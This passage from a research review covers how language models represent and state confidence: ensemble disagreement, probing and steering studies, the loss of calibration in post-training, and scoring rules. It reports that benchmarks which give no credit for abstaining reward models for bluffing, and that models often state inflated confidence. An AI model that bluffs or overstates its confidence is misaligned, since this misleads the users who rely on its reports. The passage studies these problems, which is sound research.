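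The drop has a mathematical explanation. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so if only one answer is correct, high mutual information means the ensemble hasn't put nearly all its probability on that answer. When several answers are correct, mutual information can be high even if the average prediction is right. For example, if one member puts all its probability on "Royalists" and another puts all of its on "Parliamentarians", the mutual information is 1 bit, yet their average of 0.5 and 0.5 matches the true distribution exactly.

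However, the benchmark's definition of knowledge is strict. A model that always answers "heat" is correct every time, but the benchmark counts it as badly ignorant because its probabilities don't match the frequencies in Wikipedia. The near-chance scores show that mutual information doesn't predict this mismatch, but it may still predict wrong answers.

### Opposite beliefs in different models

The members of an ensemble can hold opposite beliefs. One might have a credence of 0.99 that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and another a credence of 0.01. But each member has its own weights and can be coherent. If they all are, their average is coherent too, like the equal mixture of the librarian and the blogger.

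*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the members of a deep ensemble differ only through randomness in training. When they are trained on the same data, their disagreement therefore measures how much the data leave to chance. In an ensemble of models from different makers, some of the disagreement also comes from differences in training data.

In an ensemble built with adapters or dropout, each prediction comes from a single adapter or a single pattern of dropped parts, so disagreement between members doesn't show that one model holds both beliefs, even though the members share most of their weights. An ensemble of prompts uses identical weights throughout, but disagreement between prompts only shows that the model's answer depends on the context, as it would if the model had stored two conflicting facts.

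Agreement between members doesn't rule out conflict inside them either. Suppose two networks predict 0.99 and two predict 0.01, and they are combined into two pairs with one of each. Both pairs predict 0.5 on average, so the mutual information between the pairs is 0, and all 0.92 bits of disagreement are within the pairs. Kirsch suggests that a single large network may behave like such a pair, averaging many internal predictions before giving an output.

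In Kirsch's experiments, wider image classifiers disagreed less with one another while their accuracy stayed about the same. Splitting individual image models into varied smaller ones brought the disagreement back. Kirsch acknowledges that these patterns could have other explanations. None of the models processed language. Once extracted, the smaller models are also separate networks, so their disagreement doesn't show that the original network treated both answers as true.

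## Where a model's stated confidence comes from

Researchers calculate semantic entropy and ensemble disagreement from many outputs, but to find out how sure a chatbot is, most people just ask it. The model generates its reply the same way it generates any other text. The confidence it states may reflect something it has computed about its answer, or may only copy how people talk when they are sure. Several studies from 2026 looked inside models to find out which.

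### How researchers ask

In a typical set-up, the model answers a question, then sees the question and its answer again and rates how likely the answer is to be correct. It may choose from ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability below 0.1) to "Almost certain" (above 0.9), or give a whole number from 0 to 100. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also lets models hedge in ordinary language and converts each hedge into a distribution of probabilities.

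A model states its confidence in the text it writes, whereas researchers measure P(True) by reading the probability of a token. Suppose a model gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4. If it always writes the most probable token, it will state 90 every time, and readers of the text won't see that "50" had a probability of 0.4.

A model can be asked for its confidence before it answers, together with the answer or afterwards. Before answering, it can only rate its chance of getting the question right, but afterwards it can rate a particular answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews how published comparisons of stated confidence and token probabilities handle this choice of timing.

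A model's stated confidence often carries almost no information about whether its answer is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. If a model always gives 100%, its stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance, whatever its activations contain.

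### Computed on request or stored with the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested two hypotheses about when a model computes its confidence. The model might compute it only when asked, by looking back at the question and the answer, or it might compute it automatically while producing the answer, store the result, and retrieve it when asked.

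The order of the prompt makes it possible to tell these apart. The answer comes first, then a line break, then the request for a rating. The prompt ends with a colon, and the model writes its rating straight after it. Since attention never carries information backwards, the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request.

The main experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer Google model, on trivia questions. It answered 77% correctly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so it carried some information about which answers were correct.

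The researchers first built a steering vector by taking the average activations for 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average for 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector couldn't simply encode the difference between right and wrong. Adding the vector at the line break raised the model's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered that confidence, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but the effect there peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. This is what we would expect if the model stores its confidence at the line break and later retrieves it at the colon.

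For the patching test, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, and the model's rating fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer. Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. If the confidence had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, for example, recovering 24% of the loss would raise it to about 0.24.

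The researchers swapped activations at the line break between questions to test whether the line break only stores a description of the answer, which the model evaluates later. When they replaced the activations from a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence one, the model's confidence rating fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence didn't produce these shifts, so disruption alone can't explain them. The activations could still contain something that is only correlated with low confidence, such as how obscure the subject is.

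Blocking attention tests the first hypothesis most directly. If the model computed its confidence on request, the final colon would need to attend to the question and the answer. Blocking that attention changed the rating in only about 10% of cases, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. In a shorter prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings, peaking in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. So information seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

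There are other routes too. In the longer prompt with ten phrases, blocking the colon from attending directly to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the hundred or so tokens in between pass the information along. When no later token could attend to the answer, 70% of ratings changed, and letting only the line break attend to it reduced this to 40%. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval of stored confidence the dominant mechanism, though not the only one, but these figures suggest that other routes contribute a lot.

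The line break played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics questions, and when the model gave a number instead of a phrase. In the main experiments, the model was told not to reason in writing. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping worked, but overwriting the activations at the line break had no effect, because information about confidence was spread along the written reasoning and the model could get it from there.

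The prompt's opening sentence also states that the model will see an answer it gave earlier. That might already lead the model to evaluate the answer, so the experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, which have no such sentence.

### What the stored signal contains

Token probabilities predict stated confidence poorly, which suggests that the stored signal is more than a record of how probable the answer's tokens were. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering at the position just before the answer, where the model predicts the answer's first token, didn't change the stated confidence.

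Kumaran and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence comes from a second evaluation, which assesses how well the answer fits the question. This could let the model detect a mistake after making it, which it couldn't do if its confidence were only a readout of the probabilities that produced the answer.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives further evidence from the same position in the text. Researchers trained a probe there to predict whether the model would call its answer right or wrong when later asked to check it. The probe's score had these correlations with other measures:

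| Measure | Correlation with the probe's score |
|---|---|
| How strongly the model later favoured "right" over "wrong" | 0.91 |
| Stated confidence | 0.60 |
| Whether the answer was actually right | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.21 |

The first correlation should be high, because the probe was trained to predict that verdict. The others are more informative. The signal correlates more strongly with the model's verdict on its answer than with whether the answer is correct, and only weakly with the probability of the tokens.

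### Confidence and the decision to answer

A belief-like state should affect what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting models decline to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and got 64% right. When the researchers added a fifth option for abstaining, it abstained on 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right. The best predictor of abstention was the model's confidence in the first round, measured as the probability of its chosen option after temperature scaling. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

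To test whether confidence affects how often a model abstains, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. For each question, they measured the gap between the probability of the best real option and the probability of abstaining. They chose 25 questions with a large gap and 25 with a small one, all answered correctly, and averaged the model's activations separately for each group. The difference between the two averages was the steering vector. On 500 other questions, the model abstained 28% of the time without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

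A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real options, and another 26% to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence. The 67% figure is less impressive than it looks because the analysis measured confidence partly by the gap between the probability of abstaining and that of the best real answer. The researchers had built the steering vector from the same gap, and it also determined whether Gemma abstained, since Gemma always chose the most probable option. The experiment shows that an internal direction controls abstention, but the direction might encode reluctance to answer as well as confidence.

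The researchers also collected stated confidence, which separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. It still helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after they accounted for token probabilities. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, activations at the last token before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token-based confidence. Once the activations were known, neither measure usefully helped predict the other. The researchers therefore describe both as partial readings of one richer internal state.

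This seems to conflict with the finding that steering just before the answer doesn't change stated confidence. But the trivia questions weren't multiple choice, whereas here the model had already read all four candidate answers. A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that the second evaluation is more about whether the model would commit to its answer than whether the answer is right. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The gap was about as large in the four reasoning models as in the other four. Token probabilities,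 where available, showed no such gap on average.

Stated confidence would predict abstention better than correctness even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its estimate is below 0.5, the estimate predicts abstention perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the position just after the answer predicted the later decision to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness.

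Kumaran reads stated confidence as a measure of how ready the model is to stand by its answer. The same results could also occur if the model estimates whether its answer is right but makes the same mistake each time it evaluates that answer. The mistake would then raise or lower both its stated confidence and its decision about whether to stand by the answer, regardless of whether the answer is right.

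### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the stated confidence of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with the information about accuracy in their activations. One prompt asked only for an answer, another only for a confidence rating, and a third for both. They measured each model's accuracy on each question by sampling 50 answers. They then trained two probes on the model's activations, one to predict this accuracy and the other to predict stated confidence.

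Both probes worked. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's readings correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. But the two probes read nearly perpendicular directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

Two quantities can be related even if their directions are perpendicular. On a graph of people's height and weight, the axes are at right angles, yet taller people tend to weigh more. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even two random directions are usually almost perpendicular. In a stronger test, researchers removed from the activations ten directions that predicted stated confidence, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its predictive power. When they removed ten accuracy directions instead, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99%. Most of the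 information about accuracy is therefore separate from the information about stated confidence, at least in models of this size.

The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed a direction from low to high stated confidence and another from low to high accuracy. The cosine similarity between them was as high as 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to give a solution. At −0.63, activations associated with higher stated confidence tended to resemble those for questions the model got wrong. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", a slightly misleading name because they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

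They then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated number, steering the model on each question until it stated roughly the confidence that the probe predicted. On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral-7B, from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the models had the information they needed but failed to report it. The result does show that the information was there, but the probe was trained to extract it using questions with known answers, which is help the models did not have.

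In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that information about correctness takes up very little of a model's activation space. They gave 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, right and wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions. Probes distinguished the two kinds of answer best when they used only 2 to 8 dimensions, out of at least 768. Extra dimensions made the probes worse. For GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

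A probe might use dimensions that correlate with correctness but that the model itself doesn't use, so the researchers also swapped parts of the activations between right and wrong answers in five models. Swapping five or fewer dimensions was enough to change the predicted correctness most reliably. Steering Qwen2-7B along the correctness direction lowered its error rate from 61% to 52%, while steering along random directions made almost no difference. So the model uses this information, though not very much.

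The probes outperformed output-based methods only on misconceptions. On those questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.64 across the four models compared, while the probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. On three ordinary question sets, P(True) did about as well as the internal measure in Qwen2-7B. A probe trained only on misconceptions also did poorly on other question sets, with an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model, so the few dimensions that predict correctness on one dataset don't necessarily predict it on others. Training on several sets together helped the larger models.

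### A second evaluation or a way of talking

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) defends the sceptical view that models have learned how people talk when they feel sure, but not how reliable such talk is. People who answer questions in writing usually sound sure, so a model that imitates them will too.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found evidence for such a habit in two models with 3 billion parameters each. They looked for the components that make a model more likely to give high numbers than low ones when it rates its confidence in a wrong answer. A small set, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for 74% to 79% of this tendency. At least eight of the ten most important components were the same across question sets. Steering them reduced Llama-3.2-3B's ECE from 0.57 to 0.02 on one question set.

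But the researchers searched for these components only in cases where replacing the wrong answer with the right one made the model less confident. That choice favours components that are insensitive to the truth. The lower ECE also doesn't show that the ratings became more informative, since a model that is usually wrong can improve its ECE just by lowering all its ratings.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) studies a task in which a model's activations clearly showed that an earlier step of a calculation had been corrupted, but the model's stated confidence depended mainly on whether the final output looked plausible.

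These findings are compatible with a second evaluation. Suppose a model's internal evaluations of two answers are 0.4 and 0.7, and a learned tendency to sound sure adds 0.25 to both. The model will state 0.65 and 0.95, which are too high but still in the right order. If the tendency pushes both to the maximum, the stated numbers will be identical even though the activations still differ. The swapping experiments are hard to explain by this tendency alone, because they changed the rating without changing the visible question or answer. For the larger models, the best account is that stated confidence draws on a real evaluation of the particular answer, but is distorted by a learned tendency towards high numbers. That evaluation predicts the model's own later decisions better than it predicts the truth. In small models that nearly always state the maximum, the stated numbers may show little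 besides the tendency.

### Why a gap need not be a contradiction

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" with a stated confidence of 95%, while a probe on its activations gives a 30% probability that the answer is correct. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model believes both that Sydney is the capital and that it isn't.

The two numbers may refer to different claims. Miao and Ungar's probe reads the activations before the model has answered, so it predicts how often the model will get the question right. It could do this by detecting that the question is about an obscure subject. A low reading would then reflect the model's tendency to fail on such questions rather than its confidence in the answer "Sydney".

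Even if the probe does read the model's evaluation of its answer, a wrong report of that evaluation isn't a second evaluation. A model can have a single credence of 0.3 and convert it badly into words, just as a thermometer with its scale printed ten degrees too high gives a wrong reading of a room's one temperature. Miao and Ungar changed the stated number by steering, which is easier to explain as a change to the report than as a new belief about the question.

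Stated confidence goes along with a decision, so we can't dismiss it as mere words. But deciding to give an answer isn't the same as believing it. A quiz contestant who loses nothing by guessing should say "Sydney" even with a credence of 0.3, if every other city seems less likely. Similarly, a model may be ready to commit to an answer it considers doubtful. If it expresses that readiness as "95%", it misreports how likely it thinks the answer is to be correct.

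A model's stated confidence can also diverge from the probability of its answer during a conversation. In all 24 tests in *Not One Belief* (2026), one kind of follow-up message typically made a model's existing answer more probable without raising its stated confidence. A model can become more likely to repeat an answer already in the conversation without becoming surer that it is true, so this result doesn't necessarily support the title's suggestion that no single belief lies behind both measures.

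A model with low internal confidence and high stated confidence would hold contradictory beliefs under the strict definition only if both signals concerned the same claim in the same context and both guided what the model does. Researchers could test this by having a model plan a trip to Australia, steering each signal separately, and checking whether different parts of the plan change.

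## How well calibrated models are, and what training changes

Before post-training, language models are usually well calibrated, at least if we measure their confidence by how often they give the same answer. This calibration is a by-product of training on next-token prediction, and post-training often undoes it.

### Why predicting text produces calibration

Suppose a base model faces many questions on which it gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7, counting every wording of that answer, but the leading answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could improve its predictions by moving 0.1 of its probability from the leading answer to the others whenever this happens. On average, that would lower its log loss per question by

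0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.3) = 0.023

Training is meant to lower log loss, so it should make improvements as simple as this one. Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation of calibration on this idea. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

The rest of the explanation is less certain. It assumes that training finds every improvement a model could easily learn, which has only partial mathematical support. The adjustment is also easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. That is plausible when the model is asked to name a capital city, but not when it has to do a long calculation. The theory therefore predicts calibration in base models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction for models that reason first or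 whose later training optimized something other than log loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in over 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well, and more accurate models were no better calibrated.

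Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the model's confidence is only 0.6, but the most common answer on such problems is almost always right. In a further experiment, which supports the proposed explanation, the researchers trained small adapters to predict from the question alone which answers a Qwen model would give. The models whose answers were hardest to predict, mostly those using step-by-step reasoning, were the worst calibrated.

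The theory may also explain why image classifiers, such as those Guo and colleagues studied, can be badly overconfident even though they are also trained to minimise log loss. Developers of image classifiers often keep training after log loss on new images starts to rise, because they care about accuracy. Developers of language models monitor the loss itself and stop earlier.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a calibrated base model must get some facts wrong if those facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A program that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text very badly.

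### What post-training does to confidence

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included two plots, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, of the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4 as the capital of Australia, and these probabilities match the chance that each answer is right. If it samples its answers in those proportions, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). If it always answers Canberra, it will be right 60% of the time. Training that rewards right answers therefore pushes the probability of "Canberra" towards 1, even though the model has learned nothing new about which answer is right.

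Not all post-training has this effect. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. One, whose only post-training was to imitate example dialogues, stayed fairly well calibrated; this training still minimises log loss. Another had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and was significantly miscalibrated.

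Confidence can also drift when a model learns from its own output. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, put Qwen3-1.7B through five rounds of self-training. Its accuracy and its overall ability to rank right answers above wrong ones barely changed, but its confidence rose and its most confident answers became less reliable. Self-training need not cause this drift, because training on exact samples from a model's own distribution leaves that distribution unchanged on average. Restoring the entropy of the original model's predictions after each round corrected the problem nearly as well as temperature scaling, without labelled answers.

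The chat format may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user.

Since post-training distorts the probabilities, it is natural to ask whether an assistant can do better by stating its confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that it often could. They compared the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the confidence that models stated, either for a single guess or after listing four guesses with a probability for each. These are the calibration errors:

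| Model and questions | Agreement among ten answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, misconceptions | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as averaging squared gaps, so these numbers aren't comparable with ECEs from other studies. Listing alternatives helped most on the science questions and the questions about misconceptions. It resembles asking people to consider why they might be wrong, which makes them less overconfident. Stated confidence wasn't always better, though. On science questions, Claude 1 had an error of 0.265 when it stated its confidence for one guess and 0.216 when the researchers used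 agreement among its answers.

### Hard questions and easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident mainly on difficult tasks, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test and spotting false answers. On easier science and reading questions, every model except the smallest was underconfident.

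Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have observed it in people since the 1970s. It can occur without vanity or any other motive. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, but its confidence varies only half as much as its accuracy. It might then be 82.5% confident on the easy questions and 57.5% confident on the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its average confidence would match its average accuracy of 70%, even though it is underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones.

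Measuring the effect properly requires varying difficulty without changing the subject. Michael and colleagues did this with a test called LifeEval. Given a person's sex and current age, a model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability, so the researchers can compare each stated confidence with a known number instead of a single right or wrong outcome.

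When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose by 46 percentage points, a little over half the 82-point rise in the actual probability.

Models sold as reasoning models did much better than the others, which the researchers call chat models:

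| Model | Type | ECE | Average confidence | Average true probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.025 | 53.4% | 53.8% |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 0.029 | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.031 | 57.2% | 54.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.040 | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.063 | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.085 | 59.8% | 54.5% |
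| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.098 | 63.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.124 | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.142 | 59.9% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.185 | 72.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.267 | 79.8% | 53.0% |

The average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Nearly all the models guessed about equally well, so better guesses can't explain this gap. The reasoning models adjusted their confidence more to the difficulty of the question. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. They also gave more precise numbers, stating a multiple of 5% in 61% of their replies, while the chat models did so in 91%.

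This is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that reasoning spoils calibration, because the two studies measured different things. A model that has just worked through a problem can give a good estimate of its chances of being right even if agreement among many separate solutions is a poor guide to accuracy. The comparison on LifeEval doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Michael and colleagues told the chat models to reason step by step too, and the two groups of models differ in size and training. Some models may also have seen the life tables in their training data.

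ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 newer models, including some from 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model gave an answer and a percentage. These are some of the Brier scores:

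| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guesses with a stated confidence of 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, although it was one of Google's newest models, so newer models aren't always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question.

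ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by 0.040. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time. A constant 70.5% would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's judgment of which answers to trust was worth 0.103. By this measure the person was much better than Gemini at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though their Brier scores were almost the same. One volunteer is, of course, a very small sample.

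The scores also depend on how the researchers treated refusals. Some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models declined to quote from copyrighted books, and the researchers counted each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this teaches models to bluff, as school exams teach students to. Any guess that could be right scores higher on average than "I don't know", which always earns 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, earns an average of 0.1 points.

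A model that can answer 60 out of 100 questions and responds "I don't know" to the rest scores 60. A second model that can answer the same 60 but guesses on the other 40, with a 20% chance of getting each one right, scores 68 on average. It ranks higher on a leaderboard despite giving an average of 32 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

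Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to set a penalty to match. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper misprints it as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The model that guesses would now score 68 − 3 × 32 = −28, and the one that admits ignorance would still score 60.

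Evaluations don't train a model by themselves, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that they are not a direct cause of false statements. They affect models through developers, who choose training that raises scores. The paper's argument is better at explaining why models rarely decline to answer than why they sound so sure, because ordinary grading gives "Sydney, but I'm only 20% confident" the same score as "Sydney".

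### Rewarding honest confidence

The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models usually has the same gap. It rewards right answers and ignores whatever confidence the model states. Calibration doesn't emerge from such a reward, according to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), so developers have to train for it. One way is to subtract a Brier score from the reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

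Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability q of being right and the model states p, the average reward is

q² − (p − q)²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence, p, equals the probability that the answer is right, q. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1 earns only 0.20. When p = q, the average reward is q², so training also favors answers that are more likely to be right. If the reward were the Brier score alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0.

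RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a reward of this type. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B, and the model's average calibration improved. But the model had mostly learned how often to use each of the same few confidence values, and it still gave them to right and wrong answers alike.

The cause seems to be a lack of exploration, since reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. A model that almost always writes "95" after its answers will seldom write "40", so it gets little chance to learn when "40" would have earned a higher reward. The same problem appeared with other training methods that reward honest confidence.

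*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes a method called CREDO to get around this. CREDO takes the model's confidence from its output distribution rather than from a number the model writes, so training can adjust it directly. Accuracy and calibration both improved in the two domains tested. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which trains agents in text games and a simulated online shop, keeps the Brier-type reward but adds a term for how widely the confidence values spread.

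### What a model learns about its own accuracy

Better calibration after training doesn't necessarily mean a model has learned to detect its own mistakes. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what such training teaches. For each of ten small models, they measured the probability it gave to the correct option on thousands of multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They then trained an adapter and a probe for each model to predict this probability before the model answered, using squared error as the loss. The test questions covered topics absent from the training questions.

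Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Part of the gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of a number the model writes.

One candidate is accuracy, and the other is how concentrated the model's answers are, whether or not they are right. Yax and colleagues measure concentration as 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of the model's distribution over the options to the highest possible entropy. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its concentration is 0.88 whichever option gets the 0.97, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

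On medical questions, the trained Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option, and never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing. On arithmetic, accuracy had the stronger correlation, at 0.99 compared with 0.84 for concentration.

This is probably because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones covered new specialties. When tested on science or medicine, models trained on arithmetic had confidence that followed concentration. Across all the datasets, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed concentration instead of accuracy. The models also learned to track concentration early in training and accuracy only later.

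Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to two ways of judging a person. We can tell from the inside how settled our own opinion is on any subject. To learn that we are often wrong about a subject, we need a record of our past answers, as an outside observer would, and that record helps little on a new subject. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues' probes detected self-consistent errors best on the dataset they were trained on, and Kumaran found that stated confidence tracks commitment more than correctness.

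The experiments covered only small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models might learn more general signs of error. But training may not help if a model absorbed a false claim from its data as thoroughly as it absorbed true ones, because the model may have no internal sign that the claim is false. It would then be confidently wrong, which is different from believing both the claim and its negation.

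## How activations represent several possibilities at once

A model's output probabilities can cover many possible answers, but the model computes them all from a single vector. That vector might contain little more than the most probable answer and a measure of uncertainty, or it might contain a whole distribution over what could be true. Researchers have tested which it contains by training small models on data for which the probabilities a perfect predictor would assign to each possibility can be calculated exactly.

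### Updating a credence

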